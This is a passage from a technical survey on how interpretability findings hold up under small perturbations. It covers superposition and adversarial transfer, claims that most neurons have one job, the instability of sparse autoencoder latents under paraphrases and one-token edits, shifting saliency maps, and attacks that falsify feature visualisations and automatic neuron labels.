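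The same account explains why an attack on one network can work on another. A network performs best when features that often occur together disturb each other little, so the correlations in its training data limit how it can arrange its features. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern of correlations linked all the classes, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred.

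Ilyas and colleagues argue that attacks transfer between networks because the networks learn the same non-robust features from shared data. Both this account and the one based on shared dimensions predict that networks trained on similar data will share weaknesses, so transfer alone can't decide between them. In the artificial task, compression must have created the fragility, because no attack succeeded against a network that had enough dimensions and used the same data.

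Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. A single linear unit can be fragile without sharing its space with other features, and so can the average of 10,000 weak signals in the task from Tsipras and colleagues.

### Indirect evidence from image networks

Researchers can't yet directly set the amount of superposition in a realistic network, and measuring it would require a list of all the features the network represents, which they don't have. Gorton and Lewis therefore used sparse autoencoders as an indirect measure. They trained them on ResNet18 image networks with different degrees of robustness, allowing each autoencoder the same number of active latents (dictionary entries). The more robust the network, the more accurately the autoencoder reconstructed its activations. Gorton and Lewis take this to mean that robust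 networks have less superposition, and say they can think of no other change that would have this effect.

Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes a network ignore faint patterns in the data. The autoencoder might then do better because the network represents fewer features, even if it packs them just as tightly.

Gorton and Lewis also compared clean and attacked images. In the last group of layers, a clean image activated 126 latents on average, and an image altered by a multi-step attack activated 351. A weaker single-step attack left the number almost unchanged, at 128. An attack that exploits interference should activate many features at once, so the increase under the multi-step attack fits the theory. The increase could also occur if the attack changed many features without exploiting interference, or if the autoencoder handled unfamiliar activations badly.

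Stevinson and colleagues came closer to a direct intervention. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of vision transformers, a common type of image network, which forced the directions for the classes to overlap. They used those directions to predict how an attack that turned, say, a truck into a car would affect the scores of the other eight classes, then compared the prediction with the actual changes. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, for attacks that changed each pixel by at most 2/255.

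| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation of predicted and actual side effects | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

When the class directions overlapped heavily, they predicted the side effects of an attack very well. Overlap can also arise without a narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions carrying 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

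But the last column does not fit well with superposition as a general explanation of fragility. Overlap fell to a fifth of its highest value, while accuracy under attack hardly changed. Of the images that a network classified correctly without an attack, it still classified roughly 20% correctly under attack in the narrowest design and 15% in the widest. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to show that fragility is not just a lack of capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images improved with wider layers. The figures also suggest that overlap among the ten class directions affects the form an attack takes more than whether it succeeds. When these directions overlap little, attacks still succeed, perhaps through interference in earlier layers or through non-robust features.

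The overlaps may still help predict a model's failures. The Kempner Institute's *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) uses the geometry of a model's features to identify combinations of concepts on which the model is likely to fail, before it is tested on examples of them.

### If most neurons have one main job

The case for superposition began partly with units that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread this evidence. It attributes InceptionV1's confusing late layers to flaws in the network's design. Later improvements to the design made 99–100% of the units in the last layer easy to interpret, with no change in size or training data.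 In smaller versions, units covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated ones.

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. In Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, where a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

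Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible result in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output, and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, helps to produce the name "John" in text about two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the fourth Gospel.

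The 90% and 1% figures describe how neurons behave on sampled text that nobody chose to make a neuron respond wrongly, so they don't measure worst-case sensitivity. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) came closest to a search for extreme inputs. They had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, then used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence for the descriptions, but the text could be anything that fitted the description, whereas a test of fragility has to keep the change small and leave the described property unchanged.

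Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied to zero on each pass through the model, and its average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that weak activations contribute little to the model's predictions on ordinary text. In the worked example, however, the attack consists entirely of weak activations, each negligible on its own, that all push in the same direction. A study that concentrates on strong activations in ordinary text could therefore find every neuron clean and miss this kind of fragility.

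Activity may also be less sparse than the 92.2% figure suggests. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The interference from these active neurons depends on how much their directions overlap, which the count does not measure.

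Even if a model's neurons are clean, features could still overlap elsewhere in it. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, neurons read from and write to a shared vector called the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. A simple count supports the claim about the residual stream. Llama 3 8B has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, from which it must score more than 128,000 possible next tokens, so the directions for those tokens cannot all be at right angles.

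If Linsefors is right, a neuron with a single job can still be fragile. Its input comes from the stream along a direction that overlaps with many others, so a disturbance there could activate the neuron when the thing it detects is absent. Having a clear job did little to protect the snow unit in VGG-16, whatever caused it to fail. The 2026 findings do weaken one argument for superposition, which starts from neurons with several unrelated jobs. To find out whether neurons with one job are more stable, researchers would have to compare them with neurons that have several jobs in the same model, searching for the worst small change to each neuron's input.

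## What small text changes do to sparse autoencoder features

Researchers often label the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of a language model's neurons. When a small wording change switches a latent on or off, the model's activations may have changed, for example through interference, or the SAE may have amplified a shift that has little effect on the model.

### From an activation to a few latents

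An SAE starts by giving every latent a score. If h is the model's activation vector at one token, the scores are

s = Wh + b,

where each row of W is the direction that one latent reads, and b holds a constant for each latent. A cut-off rule then sets most of the scores to zero. The latents that survive are active, and the SAE rebuilds h by adding up their output directions, each multiplied by the latent's strength. Training rewards it for rebuilding h accurately from few latents. An SAE can have a million latents and use only about a hundred of them on a typical token.

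*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) explains that a threshold rule keeps every score above a fixed value, so the number of active latents varies from token to token, while a top-k rule always keeps the k highest scores. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a method that combines the two. It keeps the highest scores across a whole batch during training and uses a fixed threshold afterwards.

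Both rules make the output jump. With a threshold of 1, a score of 1.01 gives a strength of 1.01, but a score of 0.99 gives zero. Under a top-k rule, a latent can switch off while its own score stays the same, because another latent's score overtakes it. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) calculates the size of this jump. When two entries swap places, their scores are equal, but the output jumps by that score times the difference between their output directions.

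If the cut-off causes instability, the latents closest to it should drop out most often. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested this with paraphrases that they checked by hand for unchanged meaning. In a top-k SAE with k = 128, trained on GPT-2 Small, they sorted the active latents into eight equal groups by distance from the cut-off. After a paraphrase, 94.1% of the latents in the nearest group dropped out, compared with 0.6% in the farthest group.

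They found the same pattern in a public threshold SAE for Gemma-2 9B, an open model from Google:

| Average distance above threshold, original text | Average distance, paraphrase | Share of latents that switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.34 | 61.8% |
| 0.37 | −0.02 | 48.5% |
| 0.94 | 0.54 | 28.6% |
| 2.13 | 1.68 | 11.3% |
| 4.70 | 3.95 | 3.8% |
| 16.46 | 15.50 | 1.5% |

In the first four groups, the paraphrases lowered the scores by about the same amount, 0.4 on average. These groups differed mainly in how far a latent had to fall before it switched off. In the last two groups, the scores fell further, but almost none of the latents switched off. The exact rates for GPT-2 may not hold in ordinary use, because the researchers averaged the activations over each text before applying an SAE trained on single tokens.

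### One changed token

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) searched for the most damaging change to a single token, whereas paraphrases are not chosen to do harm. This team, which is different from the Li and colleagues who retested the CIFAR-10 experiment, used threshold SAEs for Gemma-2 2B and 9B and a top-k SAE for Llama-3 8B.

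The researchers used four datasets of short texts, each 5 to 30 tokens long. The texts were harmful requests, business headlines, positive snippets from film reviews, and sentences about art. They paired each text with one of a contrasting kind, such as a harmless question or a sports headline. To get the model to represent the topic, they added the words "The previous sentence is about" and applied the SAE at the end. They then used an automated search to replace one token of the original text or add one after it, and averaged the results over all positions.

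The overlap between two texts is the share of their k most active latents that appear in both lists. Texts in a contrasting pair started with less than 30% overlap (35% for Gemma-2 2B). When the search aimed to increase this overlap, changing one token nearly doubled it. When the search aimed to move a text away from its original latents, only about 20–30% of them stayed on the list, so the edited text overlapped with its original little more than the texts in a contrasting pair overlapped with each other.

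For each text, the researchers also selected five latents and tried to switch each one on or off. They succeeded with over 60% of them, and with about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. They consistently failed to switch on the latents with the lowest activations. Li and colleagues suspect that many of these are dead, meaning that no input activates them. Dead latents make an SAE look more stable than it is, because no attack can switch them on. In other tests, the researchers chose latents that the paired text already activated, which guarantees that some input can switch them on. The success rates therefore describe these selected latents, not a random sample from the dictionary.

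The overlap measure considers only which latents are on the list, not how strong they are. If an edit replaces the weakest 30 of 100 latents, the overlap falls to 70%, even if those 30 contributed almost nothing to the rebuilt activation. The researchers also set k to the number of latents that the paired text activates. If the original text activates fewer than k under a threshold rule, its list has to include inactive latents. Some of the lost overlap may therefore come from the bottom of the list, where small shifts in activation most easily change which latents are included.

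The cut-off can't explain all of the results, though. For the switching-off tests, the researchers chose latents that were strongly active. In a request to create a bot that posts inflammatory comments, replacing the word "a" with a Vietnamese word moved one latent from rank 3 to rank 7,949. Since the scores are a linear function of h, the model's activation must have moved considerably along the direction that latent reads. It is less clear whether the model uses that direction for anything.

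### What the two controls show

Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's activations to test whether its own representation had changed. Each probe detected one broad property: whether a text was harmful, about business, positive, or about the arts. All were correct on at least 90% of the original texts. On 600 edited texts per probe, the share of missed cases rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, with the largest rise for positive reviews in Gemma-2 2B. With Llama-3 8B, three of the four probes missed no more cases than before.

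This is good evidence that the model still represented the topic after the edits. Someone who saw most of the original SAE latents disappear might have concluded that the model no longer treated the text as a harmful request, which would usually have been wrong for these texts.

But Li and colleagues also say that the attacks do not substantially alter the model's internal representations, which a probe for one broad topic can't establish. A headline can remain recognisably about business while the model's features for retail, profit or a particular company change completely. The comparison is also uneven, because the model only had to keep the topic, while the SAE had to keep the same individual latents. A probe trained on the latents might have kept detecting the topic too. In addition, the text changes were chosen to alter the latents, not to fool the probes. Separating the SAE's fragility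 from the model's would require giving both the same task and measuring how far h moved compared with its usual variation between texts.

The other control replaced the search with ordinary rewording. A language model produced 50 versions of each text, each with one word swapped for a synonym. Average overlap with the original fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and SAE. None of the selected latents switched on or off.

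These two findings are consistent if synonyms mostly disturb latents near the cut-off. The selected latents were unusually strong or unusually weak, so they were far from the cut-off, whereas the full list also contains borderline cases. A list of active latents is therefore unreliable even without an attacker, who was not needed for about 30 points of the overlap lost in the main experiment but was needed to switch a strong latent. The search's best overlap with a paired text was only about 15 points below the overlap between a text and its own synonym versions.

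### When one word changes the meaning

A latent that switches off is fragile only if the property on its label is still there. Li and colleagues handle this by assuming that small edits make small changes of meaning. If d is the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced, and D is the resulting change in meaning, they assume that

L₁ · d ≤ D ≤ L₂ · d

for some positive constants L₁ and L₂.

In the sentence "The water is now safe to drink", replacing "now" with "currently" changes one token and hardly affects the meaning. Replacing it with "not" also changes one token, but reverses the advice. For both edits d = 1, so L₁ must be close to zero to allow for the synonym, and L₂ must be large to allow for "not". The inequality can still hold, but we can no longer use it to tell whether a given edit was harmless.

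Some of the published examples change the meaning of the text. The search turned a headline about declining sales at Federated, a retailer, into one about declining "defenses", which raised its overlap with a headline about a runner from 27.1% to 61.3%. A latent for retail sales should switch off after this change. Many other replacements were fragments of computer code that made the sentence partly nonsensical, and a single token is a sizeable part of a headline of five to ten tokens.

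One of the cleaner cases is a latent in Gemma-2 9B that responds to words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In a sentence about a man who was stabbed several times and hurled a radio against a post, replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" switched the latent off at "hurled", even though neither the word it is supposed to detect nor the action had changed. This is fragility in the full sense, but Li and colleagues report only a few such examples and give no rate.

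SAE latents can also change too little when "not" is added to a sentence. Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained probes to detect negation and tested them on unfamiliar sentence patterns. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe on the activations of Qwen 2.5 scored 1.00, while a probe on the latents of a standard SAE scored 0.85, which shows that the SAE had lost some of the model's information about negation.

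Balogh added a training penalty for SAEs that respond strongly to some edits of a given kind and weakly to others, which raised the score to 0.91. However, the penalty covered typos and synonym swaps as well as negations, and the average response to typos on Gemma 2 more than tripled. Training an SAE to respond to more changes can therefore make it more sensitive to changes that do not matter. The new SAEs separated meaningful edits from harmless ones better on Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, but not clearly on GPT-2. In a test on X-ray reports that differed only in the words "left" and "right", the Gemma 2 probe became less confident in the correct answer.

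### Latents that miss ordinary cases

A latent can also fail on unedited text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, examined a latent in Gemma-2 2B that seemed to detect words beginning with S. It had a fairly good F1 score of 0.81 (a combined measure of false alarms and missed cases, where 1 is perfect). But it did not activate on the word "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe could detect the initial S in the model's activations.

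A second latent, specific to "short", supplied the missing information. Its output direction had a small "starts with S" component, about a fifth as large as the main latent's, and the latent activated about five times as strongly on this word. Switching it off strongly affected the model's answer about the first letter, but made no significant difference once the researchers had removed the S component.

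They call this feature absorption and trace it to the way SAEs are trained. The word "short" begins with S, so an SAE that represents the word and its first letter separately needs two active latents. It can reconstruct the same activation with one by adding the S direction to the "short" latent, and training favors using fewer active latents. In a toy model with four features, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the broader feature learned not to activate when both were present.

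Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and changing the SAE's size or number of active latents did not eliminate it. According to *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, a "starts with S" latent may respond to 95% of the right words and miss an arbitrary 5%. Such gaps can look like fragility. For example, changing "small" to "short", which also begins with S, could switch off the latent even if no activation is near a cut-off.

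Absorption is easiest to study when the property is as clear as a first letter. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) devised a test for other latents. They showed a language model texts that activate a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores in a large Gemma-2 2B SAE, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

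To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, people compared them with the originals without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its usual examples, compared with 83% of real examples. Most interpretable latents performed well, but about 6% failed to activate in at least half of the cases where their examples would lead a reader to expect it. The true share could be higher, because the researchers left out latents that were rare or needed a long context.

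Larger dictionaries did worse on this test, with average sensitivity of 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. At a given size, SAEs with more active latents did better. Huang and colleagues got different results with paraphrases. For latents active on 0.5–5% of activations, dictionary size hardly mattered, and raising the number of active latents (k) from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity from 64.5% to 49.7%. Their SAEs were much smaller and their test was different, and nobody has shown which difference explains the disagreement.

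Adding a compatible description to a text can also switch off latents. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel". Adding one to five adjectives typically switched off 20–60% of the latents active on the noun alone, so the adjectives did not simply add their own latents to the noun's. Some loss is unavoidable with a top-k rule, since each newly active latent must displace another, but threshold SAEs lost latents too.

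Bolik and colleagues argue that neither interference nor absorption is enough to explain losses of this size. SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed much the same pattern. About 80% of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers scored near zero at the noun, and few scored strongly negative, so in most cases the evidence for the latent had faded and nothing was suppressing it. Some of these losses may be correct. For example, a latent for a noun that directly follows "a" should switch off when an adjective comes between them. Bolik and colleagues also found that the lost latents were slightly harder to describe than the ones that stayed.

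### Training steadier latents

Huang and colleagues tried to make SAE latents for GPT-2 more stable by widening the gap between the latents just above the cut-off and those just below it. This halved the share of texts with a very narrow gap, but it also quadrupled the SAE's reconstruction error and made the less common latents even less stable.

They had more success with a penalty that applies when a latent active on the original text falls behind its closest competitors on a paraphrase. On texts not used to choose the method, the sensitivity of GPT-2's less common latents rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The gain was smaller on Qwen 2.5 (92.9% to 94.6%), and there was none on Gemma-2 9B. The GPT-2 latents stayed active more often on the correct paraphrase (75.5% against 69.0%), but they were also active more often on a paraphrase of a different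 text (50.7% against 45.2%), so much of the improvement may come from latents being active more often in general.

In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce absorption instead. Absorption can only happen when properties reliably occur together, so they replaced 30% of the tokens in the training text with "..." to break up these patterns. With about 20 active latents per token, a score that is higher when there is less absorption rose from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia-160M, a small open model, and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma-2 2B. With 80 or 160 active latents, the Gemma score was already about 99 and fell slightly.

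Masking also helped probes trained on the latents generalize to eight datasets unlike the training data, raising average performance by 1.5 points on Pythia and 2.4 on Gemma. Probes on the models' own activations still did better, which matters to anyone who wants to use a latent as a warning signal.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) found that routing a model's activations through an SAE made the model harder to trick into giving harmful answers, but a model can give steadier answers even if its latents are unstable. Nobody has yet tested the paraphrase penalty or masking against a search like the one Li and colleagues used. Both methods train on changes that were not chosen for the harm they do, and in image networks, training on random noise gave almost no protection against a deliberate attack.

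## How explanations of image networks change under small perturbations

An explanation of an image network can change if someone alters the image, the network's weights, or the pictures that researchers use to choose a label. Only a small change to the image tests whether a feature is fragile, so attacks on the weights or the labelling pictures need to be interpreted differently.

### Object detectors on attacked photographs

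Many researchers once took units in the later layers of image networks to be detectors of objects and their parts. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) tested this with perturbed images in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*. They made ten copies of each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, aimed at the ten classes to which the networks gave the lowest probabilities, and optimised each perturbation to fool three networks at once. For each unit, they then compared the 1% of original photographs and the 1% of perturbed copies that activated it most.

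On ordinary photographs, one unit near the end of VGG-16 clearly fits the label "bird head". The attacked photographs that activated it most showed all sorts of objects, and the network misclassified most of them as birds. Attacked photographs of real birds did not activate it. The same pattern held for other units. The more specific the kind of object a unit responded to most, the fewer of its top attacked images showed that object, and the more often the network misclassified those images as that object.

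Dong and colleagues concluded that such units detect only small patterns that recur in images of one class and help to identify it, rather than objects, but the experiment doesn't establish that much. The attacks targeted the network's final answer, so they had to act through the units that produce it. The ten least likely classes for a photograph of a bird would seldom include other birds, so the attacks pushed nearly every bird away from the bird classes. Looking at the top 1% also shows only the most extreme cases, so it doesn't measure how often an attack silences the unit. Still, changes that people hardly notice did make the unit switch on for images without a bird and stay off for images with one.

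*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) suggests why late units are so vulnerable. It found that an attack on a vision transformer affects few neurons in the first layers, but its effect grows as it passes through the network.

Dong and colleagues also retrained the networks on attacked images, with a penalty for representing an image and its attacked copy differently. The ordinary and attacked images that activated a unit most strongly then showed similar things. VGG-16's accuracy rose from 0.3% to 45.7% on the attacked photographs and fell by about five percentage points on ordinary ones. But the researchers had made those attacks against the original networks. Under a new single-step attack that changed each pixel value by up to five brightness steps, the retrained network's accuracy fell to 10.2%, so its units may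 be much less stable than the similarity between the images suggests.

### Heat maps that move while the prediction holds

A saliency map is a heat map of the pixels that mattered to a prediction. The simplest kind shows the gradient of the winning class's score with respect to each pixel. Integrated gradients, another method, averages this gradient along a path from a reference image, often a black one, to the actual image. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's difference from the reference.

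Ghorbani and colleagues searched for small changes to an image that would shift its saliency map without changing the network's classification. They tested 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small network, classified correctly. In one case, a perturbation of at most eight brightness steps per pixel moved the map's highlighted area from a trailer truck to the cloud above it, while the network still classified the image as a trailer truck.

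When the researchers added random noise by moving each pixel up or down by eight steps, less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed on the list. But the overall shape of the map changed little, so a person would see less change than the list suggests. Perturbations found by search changed both the list and the shape far more. Integrated gradients resisted these best of the methods in the main comparison, but was still vulnerable.

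To see how this can happen, consider an image with only two pixels and a network that outputs the brighter one:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0).

The right-hand form is a tiny network with one unit that sets negative values to zero. Its gradient is (1, 0) where the first pixel is brighter, because only that pixel affects the output there, and (0, 1) where the second is brighter. The output bends along the line where the two pixels are equal. Two images on opposite sides of that line can differ by 0.01 in each pixel, which is between two and three brightness steps.

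| | Image A: (0.51, 0.50) | Image B: (0.50, 0.51) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, starting from black | (0.51, 0) | (0, 0.51) |
| Average gradient over noisy copies | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) |

The output is identical, but all the importance has moved from one pixel to the other. Integrated gradients does not help, because the straight path from black to image A stays on one side of the bend. SmoothGrad helps by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each pixel, the copies fall on both sides of the bend, and the map hardly changes.

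In a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so no perturbation can change the map. In a smooth but curved network, a small perturbation δ changes the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the output curves in each direction. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that many small contributions to this change can add up when an image has many pixels, just as they do in attacks on the prediction. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the perturbation direction that changed the map fastest was typically nearly perpendicular to the one that changed the score fastest, which explains how the map can change a lot while the prediction stays the same.

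### An unstable map can be accurate

A gradient map is meant to measure how sensitive the network is at one particular image, and it does so correctly both before and after the perturbation. The map changes because the network's sensitivity changes. Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that saliency maps are broken. In the two-pixel example, (1, 0) is exactly right for image A and (0, 1) for image B.

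At image A, the gradient gives the second pixel no importance. But blackening the first pixel lowers the output only from 0.51 to 0.50, because the output then depends on the second pixel. The gradient map is therefore not a list of reasons for the output. The noisy average, which divides the importance almost equally, better describes the effect of blackening the first pixel, even though it is wrong about the slope at image A. Which map to use depends on whether the reader wants to know about tiny changes or larger ones.

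Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that explanation methods often score poorly on stability tests because the network itself is unstable. They propose comparing explanation maps only between images that are close to each other and get similar scores for the predicted class. They generated such images for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and chest X-rays, and tested both a well-trained and a badly trained network on each. An older stability measure ranked the explanation methods differently for the two networks, while the new one gave the same ranking for both.

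A measure of the method alone should do this, but images with matching scores can still have different gradients. Images A and B have the same output, so this rule counts them as similar, yet their gradient maps have nothing in common. A method that computes the gradient accurately could therefore fail the new test too.

Kiourti and colleagues also tested faithfulness by replacing random groups of pixels with a reference value and checking whether the drop in score matched the importance the map had given those pixels. The most stable method was among the least faithful on this test, and SmoothGrad, which ranked second for stability, came last. Integrated gradients was among the less stable methods but did better, though the test may favour it somewhat because it also compares the image with a reference.

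### How steady current methods are

The instability that Ghorbani and colleagues found in 2017 is still present in newer networks. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, compared six attribution methods on six networks, three of them vision transformers. They added 50 random perturbations to each of 100 ImageNet photographs. For one measure, they divided the proportional change in the attribution map by the proportional change in the image and kept the largest result for each photograph. A value of 1 means the map changed by the same proportion as the image, and lower values mean steadier maps. The table shows results for four of the six methods.

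| Network | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Blur integrated gradients | New method (ERIG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 30.3 | 102.3 | 12.5 | 1.1 |
| EfficientNet | 18.8 | 17.0 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| MobileNetV4 | 23.1 | 24.1 | 9.9 | 2.2 |
| ViT-Base | 20.6 | 12.5 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| EVA-02 | 134.2 | 16.8 | 11.7 | 1.6 |
| DeiT3 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 9.6 | 0.8 |

Blur integrated gradients starts its path from a blurred copy of the image instead of a black image. The new method, ERIG, also follows a path, but at each step it spreads importance almost evenly over the pixels unless some have much larger gradients than the rest. A temperature setting controls how readily it singles out those pixels.

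Myana and colleagues report that their method is on average about 55 times as stable as the next best on ImageNet. Two of the three measures behind that figure use the absolute change in the map, which favours any method whose maps contain small numbers. On the proportional measure in the table, the gain over the next-best method ranges from 1.4 to 13 times. The choice of measure also matters for SmoothGrad, which was more stable than integrated gradients on all six networks by absolute change but less stable on two of them by proportional change.

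Stability alone is easy to achieve, because a map that gives every pixel the same importance never changes. Raising ERIG's temperature moves its maps towards this uniform map. The score in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) has the same problem, since it is 1 when small random noise leaves an explanation unchanged. Myana and colleagues warn that stability does not guarantee faithfulness, and they chose a temperature at which ERIG did about as well as the best of the other methods on faithfulness tests. One of those tests adds pixels back in order of importance and records how quickly the network regains confidence. SmoothGrad came last in this test on all six networks, which agrees with the result from Kiourti and colleagues.

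All the figures in the table come from random perturbations, so a deliberate search could find larger changes. Myana and colleagues report that ERIG kept its advantage when they chose the perturbation directions adversarially.

### Synthesised images and altered networks

Researchers can also explain a unit by synthesising an image that strongly activates it, usually starting from noise. The best-known attacks on this technique alter the network rather than the input, so they do not measure fragility.

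Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, added a small circuit to the Inception-V1 network. Part of the circuit distinguishes photographs from synthesised images with 99.5% accuracy. On photographs, a unit with this circuit still responds to feathers. During synthesis, the circuit substitutes a different unit's response, and the resulting picture shows a doughnut. The researchers could make the synthesised pictures for the last layer's units show any image they chose, including the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

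An auditor could find such a circuit by inspecting the network's design. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoided this risk by changing only the weights. They trained the network so that, in the region where synthesis starts, the unit's gradient points towards a picture of their choice. A second training objective kept the unit's responses to real images close to the originals. The synthesised image became an almost perfect copy of the chosen picture in small networks, but in ResNet-50 it contained only elements of the picture, such as a Dalmatian's eyes and fur pattern. The attack works because synthesis passes through images unlike photographs, where the unit's behaviour can change without affecting its normal function.

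This matters even when no attacker has altered the network. Geirhos and colleagues compared activations in the original Inception-V1 for a synthesised image of a class and for photographs of that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations were about as different as those for photographs of unrelated classes, and they became more similar only in the last third. A synthesised image can therefore activate the right final unit through different earlier activations than photographs do. The test covered only images synthesised for last-layer units in a single network.

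Attackers can also change which photographs activate a unit most. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, continued training an image network, AlexNet, so that the original top ten photographs for each channel in one layer no longer ranked in its top ten. Accuracy was 56.2%, compared with 56.5% after the same training without the attack. In another version of the attack, most of the top photographs for many channels showed goldfish. The synthesised images hardly changed, so one channel's top photographs were mostly of goldfish while its synthesised image still suggested cats.

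The new top photographs accurately show what activates the altered channels most, but the channels had changed considerably. The rank correlation between a channel's orderings of photographs before and after the first attack averaged 0.53, compared with 0.97 after training without an attack. In some channels, though, the top photographs changed completely while most of the ordering stayed the same.

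### Automatic labels and altered probing images

Programs that label units run a set of probing images through the network to see what activates each unit. Network Dissection, the method behind Bau and colleagues' labels, picks the concept whose location in the images best matches where the unit activates most strongly. Another program, MILAN, writes a short phrase instead.

Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, altered the probing images without changing the network. For a given unit, they searched for perturbations that lowered its activation where the labelled concept appeared and raised it where some other concept did. To change one VGG-16 unit's label from "bus" to "bed", they altered 2,532 of 63,296 images, by at most three brightness steps per pixel value. With a limit of four steps and less than 10% of the images altered,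 they changed the Network Dissection labels of 96% of the units tested in VGG-16's last convolutional layer and 99% in ResNet-50's. In the first VGG-16 layer they examined, they changed 52%.

The researchers designed the perturbations separately for each unit, so these percentages do not mean that a single corrupted collection relabelled nearly the whole network. The attack depends on fragile units because it alters images slightly to change the units' responses. But the network's weights stayed the same, so every unit still responded to clean photographs exactly as before, and the new labels were wrong because they were based on the altered images.

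Srivastava and colleagues also added random noise to every probing image, with a standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. This changed about 6% of the Network Dissection labels and 29% of MILAN's descriptions in VGG-16's last convolutional layer. The 29% includes some harmless rewording. For example, a change from "plants" to "green grass" met their threshold for a successful manipulation.

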